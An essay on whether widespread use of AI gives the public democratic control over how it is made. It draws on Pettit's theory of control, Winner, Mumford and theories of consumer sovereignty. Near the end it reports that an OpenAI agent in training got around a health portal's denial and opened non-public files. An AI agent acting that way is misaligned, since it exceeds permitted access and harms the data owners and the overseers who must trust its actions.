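# Does Broad Access to Technology Give the Public Control over How It Is Made?

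## What access, production and democratic control mean

In business, democratising a technology means making it available to many people. In politics, the word has an older meaning, which is giving people control over the decisions they live under. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) have used it both ways. Microsoft said in 2016 that it would democratise AI by taking it "from the ivory towers" and making it "accessible to all", partly by building AI into every application on every device. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later wrote that his company wanted access to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its benefits and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". AGI usually means AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. Microsoft could keep its promise in full and still make every decision about the product itself, but OpenAI could not,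 because sharing governance means sharing those decisions.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes both statements and identifies four things AI companies mean by "democratisation": democratising the use, development, profits and governance of AI.

In its plainest sense, democratising a technology means enabling more people to use it. People spoke of 3D printers this way in the early 2010s, when ordinary buyers began to acquire and run them. For AI, this requires low prices, simple interfaces and, in some regions, an internet connection. Democratising development means that more people help to design and build AI. BigScience, a project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face and funded by the French government, brought together over 1,000 volunteers, who within a year produced BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.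 Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, through taxes, donations or a "Windfall Clause", a firm's binding pledge to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they pass a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI is built and used. Ways to do this include legislation, standards bodies, referendums and citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public, picked by lot, hears from experts and debates a question.

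Seger and colleagues argue that "democratisation" of use, development and profits means almost the same thing as accessibility. Each kind lets more people use a tool, help to build it or share in the profits, but none settles who decides how far that access should extend. Development is a partial exception, because a volunteer who helps to build a model presumably has some say over it. She still has no say over models that other people build, nor do most of the people affected by her model have a say over it.

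Democratic governance can even require less access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running it themselves, and someone with bad intentions could use it to find new toxins. A public that weighed this up might decide to license a few laboratories and share the medicines instead of the tool. Democracies often impose restrictions like this. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, Seger cites speed limits, restrictions on owning firearms and controls on medication. A public might also vote for unlimited access. Because access is only one possible result of a democratic decision, it cannot replace the decision.

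Seger's example of access without democratic control is Stability AI, a company that let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended the release as an alternative to having "a centralised, unelected entity" control such a powerful technology. The release was not necessarily a mistake, but a single company had decided for everyone that a tool which can produce both art and fake images of real people should be free to all.

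Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* uses nearly the same four headings and observes that most public discussion concentrates on use and development. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers use the term. They collected 1,537 papers containing words such as "democracy" or "democratise", published before 24 November 2023, from three leading machine-learning conferences and the main archive of research on language processing. After discarding irrelevant hits (names of organisations, sample sentences from datasets), they kept 506, of which 213 referred to democratising something. Of those 213, 59% did not identify what would bring the democratisation about, and 75% named no goal. When papers did name a cause, it was often that a method needed less computing power, time or money. The usual goals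 were to widen access and to let people without expertise use the technology. Papers that mentioned democracy in other contexts tended to associate it with deliberation, debate and decision-making.

The percentages probably overstate slightly how often papers gave no cause or goal. One annotator coded causes and goals only from the sentences containing the word, so a paper that gave them a paragraph later could be counted as giving none. Subramonian and colleagues checked for this by reading 30 of the papers closely, and found no discussion of exactly what was being democratised and no plan for doing it. They recommend that researchers who mean access should write "access". The study covers academic usage up to late 2023, so it doesn't show what companies or the public have meant by the word since.

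### How developers make and deliver a model

Access to a finished product is easier to picture than its production, and asking who controls production makes little sense without some idea of what there is to control.

A developer, meaning a company or other body that trains AI models, begins with a plan and a budget. It gathers enormous amounts of data, which for a language model is mostly text and computer code. It also needs computing power ("compute"), which comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. In outline, a training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a better prediction slightly more likely. The program repeats this an immense number of times, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Running the model requires the weights and enough computing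 power, and anyone who has both can do it. Developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, which shapes its manner and which requests it refuses.

Developers deliver a model in two main ways. Under hosted access, the model runs on its owner's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The owner keeps the weights private. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, though the data and training code may stay secret. Seger and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from models that only a select group of developers know about to systems the public can download in full. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, however its developer delivers it.

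Somebody has to make a decision at every one of these steps.

| Step | Production decisions |
|---|---|
| Planning | What to build and for what purpose; how large to make it and how fast to go; what to leave unbuilt |
| Data | Whose writing, pictures and code to use; whether to ask or pay them; which languages to cover |
| Computing power | How much to buy; where to put the data centres; how much to spend on safety work and how much on the next model |
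| Training | Which behaviour to reward; what the model should refuse; when to pause or stop |
| Testing | Which dangers to look for; whether outsiders may look too; which findings would hold back a release |
| Release | Whether to host the model, publish its weights or keep it in-house; who may use it, for what and at what price |
| Afterwards | When to alter or withdraw the model; what to do with users' data; who gets the profits |

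Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that an AI system's output is primarily the result of design decisions like these, and that talk of AI "deciding" things diverts attention from the organisations responsible. This claim is rather strong, since developers don't foresee everything a trained model will do and don't choose all of its traits. But they do choose the data, the training and when to release the model, and public control depends on whether the public has a say in those choices.

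In the table, access falls under release, and the developer grants it. A person can have excellent access to a model but no part in anything the table lists, including the release that gave her access.

### Influence, control and Pettit's three conditions

A user may still affect what the developer does next. Seger and colleagues note that developers release their tools widely partly to learn how people use and misuse them, so that they can improve the next version. A user whose conversations expose a fault has therefore influenced production, perhaps without knowing it. Influence in this sense is any effect a person has on a decision, intended or not. Control is influence that pushes the decision in a direction the person has chosen.

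The distinction between influence and control comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) retells his example. A man who waves his arms in the middle of a crossroads influences the traffic by causing chaos, while a police officer who does the same controls it by imposing a pattern.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to the defenders of the Roman Republic and holds that people are free when they do not live at the mercy of another's will. A state makes and enforces laws, so it seems to have people at its mercy. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that a state can rule people without dominating them if they control it. He holds that they control it only if their influence is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". That is, the people must share the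 influence equally, it must not depend on the goodwill of those they are trying to control, and it must work.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. If owners in a block of flats vote by floor area and one landlord owns most of the building, the landlord wins every vote. The votes are binding and nobody can take the small owners' votes away, but the owners do not share control equally. In a café, the manager might let the staff set the weekly rota, with one vote each, and always follow their decision. If she can take back control of the rota whenever she likes, their influence depends on her goodwill. The condition that influence must work fails when a town council gives every resident three minutes to speak at a legally required hearing on a new car park, even though it signed the building contract the week before.

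The condition about goodwill is perhaps the least familiar, because a kind master and an obedient servant can produce the same results for years. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, illustrates the difference with a passport. You spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and he refuses. He has interfered with you but does not dominate you, because you set the terms. If he had taken the passport on his own initiative, he would dominate you even on the days when he gladly handed it over.

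Pettit concedes that nobody can set a state's terms alone, because everyone else has the same claim to set them. The most anyone can ask for is an equal share in a common system of control. He judges whether that system is effective enough by how people can reasonably view decisions that hurt them. If the authorities rezone your street and your house loses value, you should be able to regard this as tough luck, like bad weather, without good reason to resent it as the doing of somebody's will over which you and your neighbours had no control. Pettit does not demand perfection, since any workable arrangement leaves officials some discretion, but he thinks that even the best existing democracies would need many amendments to meet his standard.

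Pettit also requires popular influence to push the state in a direction that every citizen who is willing to live on equal terms with others is in fact disposed to accept. Ingham doubts that a divided society has any such direction. He also argues that the institutions Pettit sketches would secure something weaker, a government that breaks none of the norms everybody accepts, and he uses a small model to show how such a government could respond to a citizen's change of mind by moving away from what she wants. The model has two citizens, three possible policies (x, y and z) and a government that likes z best, then x, then y. Both citizens accept a norm of fair opportunity that permits only x and y, so the government picks x. The second citizen dislikes this because she also holds a norm of merit that permits only y. She then drops both norms and adopts a principle of redistribution that permits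 only x. But the two citizens now share no norm that excludes z, so the government switches from x, the only policy she now approves of, to z, which she finds unacceptable.

Ingham's argument concerns what the influence must achieve and does not undermine the three conditions on the influence itself. It also gives a reason to be wary of very general principles, because a rule that everyone can agree to may rule out hardly anything that a government or company would like to do.

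Democratic control is control by the people subject to a decision, under Pettit's three conditions. Those people are not always users. A novelist whose books were used as training data is subject to the developer's decisions even if she has never used a chatbot. Pettit wrote about states, which coerce citizens who can rarely leave, and whether companies should be held to the same standard is disputed. His conditions are still a good test of how much control people have, whatever one thinks they ought to have. They apply equally to every way users or citizens might steer the production of AI, whether by buying or abandoning a product, complaining, or modifying a model, or through consultation, law or ownership.

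## The argument that widespread use is not democratisation

The case against treating wide use as democratisation takes only a few steps.

1. The public has democratic control over the production of a technology only if the people subject to production decisions have an influence on them that meets Pettit's three conditions (it is equally shared, independent of the producer's goodwill, and effective).
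2. Everybody could use a technology while almost nobody outside the company that makes it had such an influence.
3. People could have such an influence over a technology that most of them may not use.
4. If each of two things can exist without the other, neither amounts to the other.
5. So widespread use does not amount to democratic control, and democratic control does not amount to widespread use.

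The claims that universal use can exist without control, and control without use, are only about what is possible, so one actual case is enough to establish each. The definition of democratic control is more open to dispute, because there is an old and respectable view that democracy is about something other than who decides.

Access and control can combine in four ways, and all four have real examples.

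| | The public controls production | The public does not control production |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can use it | Electricity from a rural co-operative, whose customers own it and elect its board | The Ford Model T, which millions of people bought from a company that one family came to own |
| Most people cannot use it | Prescription medicines, which elected legislators keep off the open shelves | Moulding machines in a Chicago factory of the 1880s, which the owner installed to break a union |

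Public control over technology is a matter of degree. In the United States, whatever control the public has over prescription drugs comes through the legislature and the regulator. A 1951 act of Congress, for example, required a prescription for any drug that is unsafe to take without medical supervision. Manufacturers must follow the rule even if they oppose it. A healthy person who has never needed a strong painkiller has the same vote as a patient who takes one every day. People do not share this control equally, since drug companies can afford lobbyists and most patients cannot, but taking a drug does not give anyone more of it.

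Nuclear weapons are a poor example of a technology that can be restricted without making society less democratic. No private citizen may own one, but secrecy surrounds them and an American president can order their use without anyone else's consent. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, uses a more everyday example, the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab. Parents in the 1950s could buy their children this science kit for measuring the radioactivity of uranium and other elements. Rules now prevent such sales, and hardly anyone thinks democracy has suffered as a result.

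In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) describes the pneumatic moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick II installed at his reaper factory in Chicago. McCormick bought them at an estimated cost of $500,000 while he was fighting the iron moulders' union. Unskilled men could run the machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than the old method. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. The skilled moulders could neither use the machines nor vote on them. Winner argues that important choices about a technology, such as whether to have it and how to design it, come before anybody uses it.

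### A car for the great multitude

The Model T is probably the best-known case of access without control. When the Ford Motor Company introduced it in 1908, cars were still for the well-off. Henry Ford wanted to build "a motor car for the great multitude", as he put it in his 1922 memoir *My Life and Work*, at a price that anyone on a good salary could pay. The price of the touring version fell from an initial $850 to $290 by 1925, largely because of the moving assembly line, which the company introduced in 1913 and which cut the time needed to assemble a chassis from about twelve hours to an hour and a half. By the time production ended in 1927, the company had built more than 15 million Model Ts.

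Many people bought the Model T, but Henry Ford decided how it was designed, and from 1914 to 1925 it came only in black. He also decided what to do with the profits, and the only outsiders with legal standing to object were shareholders. In 1916 he stopped paying special dividends so that he could cut prices and build a vast new plant on the River Rouge, near Detroit. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In February 1919 the Supreme Court of Michigan ordered the company to pay its shareholders about $19 million, but declined to interfere with its expansion plans.

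Ford had by then resigned as president in favour of his son Edsel, and he let it be known that he might start a new company to make an even cheaper car. Shareholders in the old company could expect this to reduce the value of their shares. By July his agents had bought out every minority shareholder for about $106 million, and Ford, his wife and his son owned the whole business. The company made most of the 15 million cars after that, so millions of households were gaining access to the car while only three people owned the company.

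The Dodges wanted larger dividends and Ford wanted cheaper cars, so it would be a mistake to see the Dodges as acting for the public. If the shareholders had had more control, the public might well have had less access. That possibility counts against the view that access grows whenever more people share in control.

Owning a Model T gave nobody a say in decisions about the next car. Buyers did influence Ford through their purchases, which some economists would call votes, and he dropped the Model T after many of them switched to Chevrolet. People who never owned a Model T, such as pedestrians who had to avoid the cars, had even less influence.

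### The computer as an equaliser

Ford promised people a car, but seventy years later enthusiasts for the personal computer promised political power as well as a machine. J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected politics to become "a giant teleconference" in which citizens with home computers would question candidates and debate policy for months. Others predicted that cheap computers would gradually erase the differences between rich and poor, because information would be the main form of wealth and would reach everybody.

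In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, Winner (1984) described an "almost religious conviction" that broad access to computers would automatically produce a better world. He found four assumptions behind it: that people are short of information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information strengthens democracy and distributes power more equally.

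On the supposed shortage, he replied that the enthusiasts had confused a supply of information with the educated ability to use it. If supply were the problem, building a library in every town that lacked one would cure ignorance, but this would do little for people who had never learned to read well. Information also does not turn into knowledge by itself. The US Army was then rejecting a fairly high percentage of would-be recruits because they could not read military manuals. These young people had picked up plenty of information from school, television and life, but had not learned to turn it into practical skill.

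Winner granted that knowledge sometimes brings power. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect his crop. But the farmer already owns the trees and is free to act on what he knows. People with political knowledge often have no such opportunity, and Winner thought their knowledge could then bring only an "enlightened impotence". For example, villagers could read every page of the plans for a dam that will flood their village and still have no means of stopping it.

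He argued that democracy is distinguished by its recognition that people are capable of governing themselves and have a rightful claim to do so. A network that spreads information does not establish that claim or give anyone a political office. If few citizens take part in politics, the reason may be that they have too few opportunities to influence policy, or that the choices are so dull that boredom is a reasonable response. The remedy would then be more opportunities or better choices. He also noted that television had brought political news into American homes during decades when voting declined.

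The remaining hope was that a small computer on every desk would let citizens stand up to large organisations. Winner compared this with the old revolutionary belief in arming the people, and recalled that the Paris Commune of 1871 had arms and lost to a better-equipped army. Someone with a personal computer, he wrote, is no more a match for the National Security Agency than someone with a hang glider is for the US Air Force. The comparison works because political power is relative. If everyone's computing improves, including the agency's, citizens can do more than before without becoming more powerful relative to the agency. Winner thought large corporations, public bureaucracies and armed forces would gain most, because they were best placed to exploit the new machines.

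Most of Winner's replies attack the claim that computers bring information, information brings knowledge and knowledge brings power. Refuting one of those steps does not rule out other ways that computers could give people power. A thousand people with computers can organise a strike or a campaign, even though a thousand people with hang gliders are still no air force. In a later essay, *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship* (2005), Winner saw considerable promise in Howard Dean's internet campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination.

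His evidence on voting is also out of date. He reported in 2005 that turnout in the United States was usually half or less, but in 2020 about two-thirds of eligible Americans voted for president. Neither figure has much to do with who decides what computers to build. Only the reply about the claim to rule bears directly on the numbered argument, because it concerns what democracy consists of and could not be refuted by a later rise in turnout.

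The 2005 essay adds a good example of equal access producing unequal results. Political parties used computer models to predict voting preferences down to particular street corners, and redrew congressional districts to suit themselves. By Winner's count, fewer than 40 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives were still competitive. Any citizen could own a computer by then, but only the people who drew the maps could use one to change the districts.

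Winner allowed that a society full of computers might also have participatory democracy and social equality if people made a concerted effort to limit concentrations of power. But he complained that enthusiasts seldom proposed such an effort because they expected computers to bring these about on their own, and that meanwhile the "important decisions are left in private hands".

### The magnificent bribe

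Winner placed himself in a tradition of critics that included Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology and cities. Mumford thought mass access was a poor substitute for control and also a threat to it, because people might give up control in exchange for access.

Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, defined democracy as "giving final authority to the whole, rather than the part". He divided technics, meaning technology and the way people organise it, into two kinds. Democratic technics is small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who works with it directs it, even when it uses machines. Authoritarian technics puts masses of people under central direction, and it began with the kings who raised armies of labourers for vast building works. Mumford believed that modern industry had revived the authoritarian kind and greatly improved it by offering everyone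 a share of its goods, whereas the old kings had relied on force and kept most of the wealth.

Mumford called the system's offer "a magnificent bribe". Each person may have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in amounts that even the rich had seldom enjoyed. In return, she must ask only for what the system provides and accept all of it, in the quantities that suit the system. Mumford admired many of these goods, but he thought people had failed to consider what they gave up for them.

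Ford's workers accepted an offer rather like the one Mumford described. In 1914 the company roughly doubled their pay to five dollars a day, but much of the increase was conditional, and it sent investigators to workers' homes to check whether they were sober, thrifty and clean. Ford's customers, by contrast, paid for a car and could have kept using horses. Mumford's claim that "no further choice remains" to someone who has accepted the system is therefore much too strong. He also romanticised the workshop and the village, where a master or a husband often gave the orders. His suggestion that comfortable people may stop asking for a say is more plausible, but he gave no evidence of how often this happens. Like the computer enthusiasts' hopes, it is a claim about the effects of access, except that here access makes control less likely.

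### The kindly master

Mumford's system requires something in return for what it provides, but republican writers also considered a master who demands nothing. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Pettit described a slave whose master is "very kindly, gentle", lets him do more or less as he likes, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still counted the slave as unfree, since he could do as he liked only because the master allowed it.

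Pettit finds the same complaint in the history of the American colonies. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but it also passed the Declaratory Act, in which it claimed "full power and authority" to make laws for them. The colonists had got what they asked for, but only as a favour. Pettit thinks a virtuous ruler would not solve the problem either. Even the virtuous can turn corrupt or have a weak moment, so their subjects would still depend on their staying good.

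Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, also imagines a person who finds every door open but must pass a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Someone with hosted access to an AI model is in a similar position. The model's owner may leave that access unchanged for years, but it may also alter the model overnight, raise the price or close the account. A Model T owner was better off in this respect, because once he had paid, he could drive the car for as long as he could mend it, without Ford's permission. Neither the car owner nor the hosted user controls production, but the hosted user also depends on the producer for continued access.

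Chatbot users are not slaves, and a customer who can easily switch to an equally good chatbot has little to fear from the owner of the one she uses. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) treats another's power to interfere as clearly objectionable when it reaches a person's basic liberties, such as communicating with others or managing her own affairs. Losing a program that writes limericks would not affect those liberties, but losing one on which her livelihood depends might. The point about access holds even if the master is neither cruel nor very important, because he can give the slave everything he asks for without giving him any say over what the master does.

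### Democracy as equality of condition

All of this assumes that democracy is about who decides. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who wrote *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), started instead from equality of condition, which struck him more than anything else in the United States. He meant roughly that people had no fixed ranks and lived on similar terms. He noticed it even in their belongings. When only the rich had watches, he wrote, nearly all watches were good ones, but by his time few were worth much and everybody had one.

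The American historian Daniel Boorstin saw the spread of mass-produced goods as a form of democracy. In *The Americans: The Democratic Experience* (1973), he called his chapter on ready-made clothes "A Democracy of Clothing". Television impressed him even more, and Winner quotes him praising its power "to create a whole new democratic world". On this view, a cheap and reliable car is democratic in itself, regardless of who owns the factory.

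The view that widespread use is democratising has considerable merit. A farming family with a Model T could get to a town, a doctor or a better school, and could travel on the same road as the banker. Critics of the view concede this. Mumford described a share in society's goods for every member as "the basic principle of democracy". Winner accepted that consumer goods and popular entertainment had arguably helped to democratise modern life, because the market has to respond to popular tastes. He then asked whether this had made any difference to power and policy.

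The philosopher Niko Kolodny's theory of social hierarchy could strengthen the view. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that people have a claim against standing below others in a social hierarchy, and that having less status for no good reason is one way of standing below them. If he is right, cheap goods that remove the visible marks of rank address something democrats have good reason to dislike.

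Pettit replies with the example of the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If inferiority were the only thing wrong, a thoroughly well-meaning Torvald who regretted his power would solve Nora's problem, even if the law stayed the same. Most readers will feel that she would still have a complaint. If so, it matters who decides, even between people who treat each other as equals.

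The appeal to equality of condition only partly answers the argument. It shows that "democratic" has a second legitimate sense, and a company that makes a useful product cheap for everyone may be entitled to use the word in that sense. But the company cannot then use the word to suggest that the public has a say in how the product is made, because people can be equal in the goods they own and still have no say in how those goods are made.

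Tocqueville's work gives little support to the view that equality of condition makes control unnecessary. He feared that equal and comfortable citizens might submit to a mild, fatherly government that looked after their needs and pleasures and involved them only through occasional elections. He also thought manufacturing might produce a new aristocracy. As conditions became more equal, he reasoned, more people would want manufactured goods, and low prices would decide which manufacturers succeeded. Large factories could make goods most cheaply, so rich and able men would go into manufacturing and rise far above their workers. The demand for affordable goods was therefore part of his explanation of how power over production might become concentrated, an explanation that fits Ford rather well.

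### Whether access can still lead to control

Widespread use of a technology and public control over how it is made can each exist without the other, but use could still help bring about control. Winner denied that access to computers would spread power automatically, and Mumford feared that access to goods would make people give power up. Both are claims about the effects of access, and defining use and control as different things does not show whether either claim is true.

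Widespread car ownership may have both helped and hindered safety regulation. Most American households owned a car by 1966, when Congress passed the first general law on federal safety standards for cars. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book on dangerous cars had helped bring the law about, probably got a hearing more easily because so many Americans drove. But drivers also had reasons to resist anything that made cars more expensive or harder to use. Ownership alone did not produce the standards. Congress had to pass a law, and a regulator had to enforce it against the manufacturers.

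How much control access gives users depends on how they can influence decisions about the technology. A buyer may be able to withhold money the producer needs or alter her own copy of the product. She may also be able to vote for a body that the producer must obey, but she would have that vote even if she did not use the product.

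## Buying, leaving and complaining as ways to steer a producer

Buyers had no formal authority over Henry Ford, but when they left the Model T for Chevrolet, he could not go on making cars that people would not buy. Many economists consider this normal. They think buyers direct production through what they choose to buy, a view called consumer sovereignty, and that a businessman who seems to be in charge is closer to a servant. If they are right, the public already has a good deal of control over any technology it pays for.

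### Every penny a ballot

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Human Action* (1949) that consumers direct production. Businessmen steer the ship, he wrote, but they are "bound to obey unconditionally the captain's orders", and the captain is the consumer. Buyers can give these orders through their purchases alone. Suppose that two companies sell chatbots and people start to prefer the first because it explains medical letters clearly. Their choice determines which chatbot is developed next as well as which one sells now. The first company's revenue rises and its rival's falls. The profit pays for more engineers and chips and gives investors a reason to put in more money, which the company will spend on the kind of features that attracted customers. The rival can copy those features or find something else that people want. If it does neither, it will eventually go bankrupt, and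 other companies will hire its staff.

Consumers' choices also affect companies that don't sell to the public. The chatbot company has to buy its chips from whoever offers the best value, or a thriftier competitor will undercut it, and the chipmaker has to choose its suppliers the same way. Mises concluded that consumers ultimately direct every stage of production, including factories they have never heard of.

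He took from the American economist Frank Fetter the idea that the market is a democracy in which every penny is a ballot, but he thought the comparison gave democracy too much credit. Votes for the losing side in an election have no direct effect, but on the market "no vote is cast in vain". Publishers print detective stories for the majority and lyric poetry for the few, and bakers make special bread for people on diets. If a city chose one chatbot by referendum and 70% of voters wanted a brisk one, the other 30% would have to accept it. In a market, companies can sell each group the chatbot it prefers. Buyers can also switch at any time instead of waiting years for the next election.

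The phrase "consumers' sovereignty" comes from a 1936 book by W. H. Hutt, an English economist who taught in Cape Town. As Desmarais-Tremblay explains in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt meant it as an ideal for judging economies. Consumers are sovereign as long as they keep the power to buy or refuse and do not hand it over to the state. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, points out that Hutt paid little attention to whether markets are efficient. Like Pettit, Hutt asked who should have power in a free society, and part of his answer resembles Pettit's. He thought that if everyone had equal opportunity, market forces were so impersonal and impartial that people should not resent their effects. A shopkeeper whose customers drift away has had tough luck, because nobody has imposed their will on her.

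Buying also does well on the condition about goodwill, because a customer needs nobody's permission to stop paying and the company cannot overrule her. But it does very badly on the condition that people share influence equally.

### Who has the pennies

Imagine an AI service with 1,000 customers. Most use it for free, some pay a monthly subscription, and a few are firms that have built it into their business.

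| Customers | Number | Each pays per month | Total per month | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 950 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Subscribers | 45 | $20 | $900 | about 8% |
| Firms | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | about 92% |

The service would lose $900 a month if all 45 subscribers left, but $2,000 if just one firm did. So when the firms want a tool for monitoring their employees and the subscribers want better privacy, the service has an obvious reason to build the monitoring tool first. A free user who leaves may even save the service money, since it no longer has to run the model for her.

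Free users have some influence because their conversations can help improve the model, a few of them will subscribe one day, and a large audience impresses investors. The service could also show them advertisements, but then the advertisers would be paying, and in Mises's comparison of spending to voting, the advertisers would have the votes.

Mises admitted that the rich cast more votes than the poor, but argued that in a pure market economy people become rich only by serving consumers well, so the inequality results from earlier votes. This is doubtful as an account of actual fortunes, since some people inherit theirs. Even if it were true, someone who made her money in roof tiles would have won the public's approval only for her roof tiles, and it would be strange if that entitled her to a hundred times her neighbour's say over AI.

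A better reply is that the firms' money comes from their own customers. If one of the five is an insurer, its $2,000 reflects what thousands of policyholders want, just as Mises thought orders pass from shops to factories. But the policyholders chose the insurer for its premiums and cover, and probably don't know which AI model it uses, so its spending passes on their demand for cheap insurance without any opinion they have about AI.

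Late in life Hutt applied the comparison with voting in the other direction. He opposed apartheid, and the South African government revoked his passport for a few years. Yet when he considered how the country might move to a wider franchise, he proposed weighting votes by income or taxes paid, to counter the effects of giving black citizens the vote. Most democrats would find this outrageous, although buyers' influence in a market is weighted in much the same way. Few people mind that weighting when the question is which bread to bake, but the objection becomes serious when people offer spending as a substitute for citizenship.

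### What buyers cannot order

Customers can only accept or reject a product as a whole. A subscriber may love a chatbot's answers, dislike the fact that it learned from novels without their authors being asked, and have no view on where the data centres should go, but her $20 payment doesn't show any of these distinctions. She could switch to another company, but if every developer uses novels in the same way, switching will not express her objection. She also can't choose a slower pace of development, because other customers will keep funding the faster pace even if she gives up chatbots altogether.

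Defenders of the market would say that if a product people want is missing, somebody will supply it to make money, and somebody often does. But this gives the initiative to the seller, as Mises recognised. Mises Wire, an online magazine of free-market economics, notes that some fifty pages after calling the consumer the captain, he returned to the importance of entrepreneurs. They think of new products and take the risk, and consumers then accept or reject the result. Hardly anyone can afford to supply the missing product when it is a frontier model.

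Owners may also value something else above profit. Mises's follower Murray Rothbard complained in *Man, Economy, and State* that the "metaphorical shibboleth" of consumers' sovereignty had misled even the best economists. He argued that producers are not the consumer's subjects, because they are free to earn less and do as they like. An AI company with patient investors can do this for years.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised a more basic objection in *The Affluent Society* (1958), arguing that modern producers create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and through people's desire to keep up with their neighbours. If a company persuades people to want something and then sells it to them, the sale is poor evidence that buyers control what it makes. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, apart from the most basic. Nobody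 would long for novels if nobody had written any, yet we don't conclude that novelists control their readers. He said that producers try to persuade us, but they compete with one another and none of them determines what we want.

Hayek was right that a learned want can still be one's own. But a weaker version of Galbraith's point holds, because it is harder to say that buyers chose the direction of production when the producer helped choose it for them. Even Hutt doubted the social value of what he called "persuasive advertisement".

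Buying gives no influence to people who are harmed but aren't customers. In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, one of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as searching websites) requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal denied the request, but the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. Officials believe these held aggregated statistics and no personal medical information, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

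The OpenAI model that breached an Australian government health portal was still in training, so no customer could have prevented the breach by refusing to buy it. Nor could anyone complain at the time. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), but OpenAI did not find out until August and told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. Australian subscribers could then cancel, but most of the people with a reason to object were probably not subscribers. Their government could still object on their behalf. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese raised the matter with Sam Altman and announced an investigation, which would also examine why the government's own systems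 had missed the breach.

A defender of the market can fairly say that trespass is a matter for courts rather than shoppers, and Mises assumed that a state would protect property. On this view, control over this kind of harm has to come from the law.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists mostly voice, but customers and citizens use both.

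Exit is simple and hard to ignore, but a company that loses 1,000 subscribers may have no idea why. Complaints can identify the problem exactly, but the company can ignore them. The two work best together, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could leave. They can also interfere with each other. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though shippers could use lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most effective critics, and the government made up the lost revenue. In his account, loyalty can keep such customers around long enough to complain.

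### Leaving ChatGPT

Leaving one chatbot for another looks easy, since many of the 237 users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used two or three services. In the previous six months, 67% had used ChatGPT, 48% Google's Gemini, 25% Anthropic's Claude and 24% the Chinese service DeepSeek. Of the 14 who had moved to Claude as their main tool, 11 had come from ChatGPT.

These overlapping percentages are not market shares, and the respondents were probably more adventurous than most people. In the survey, ChatGPT's users outnumbered Claude's by less than three to one. The app-analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at sixty times Claude's in early March 2026. The two figures measure different things, but they are so far apart that we can't infer much from the survey about how readily the average ChatGPT user would leave.

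Some users would also lose more than others by switching. A person who asks for the occasional recipe can switch in a minute. Someone who has spent a year teaching a chatbot about her business must start again unless she can transfer its memory, and a firm that has built its software around one company's API must retest everything on the new model. The customers with the most spending power may therefore find it hardest to leave, although they can afford to prepare for it.

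The best-measured boycott of an AI service began at the end of February 2026. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, in which the department had agreed to similar limits. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

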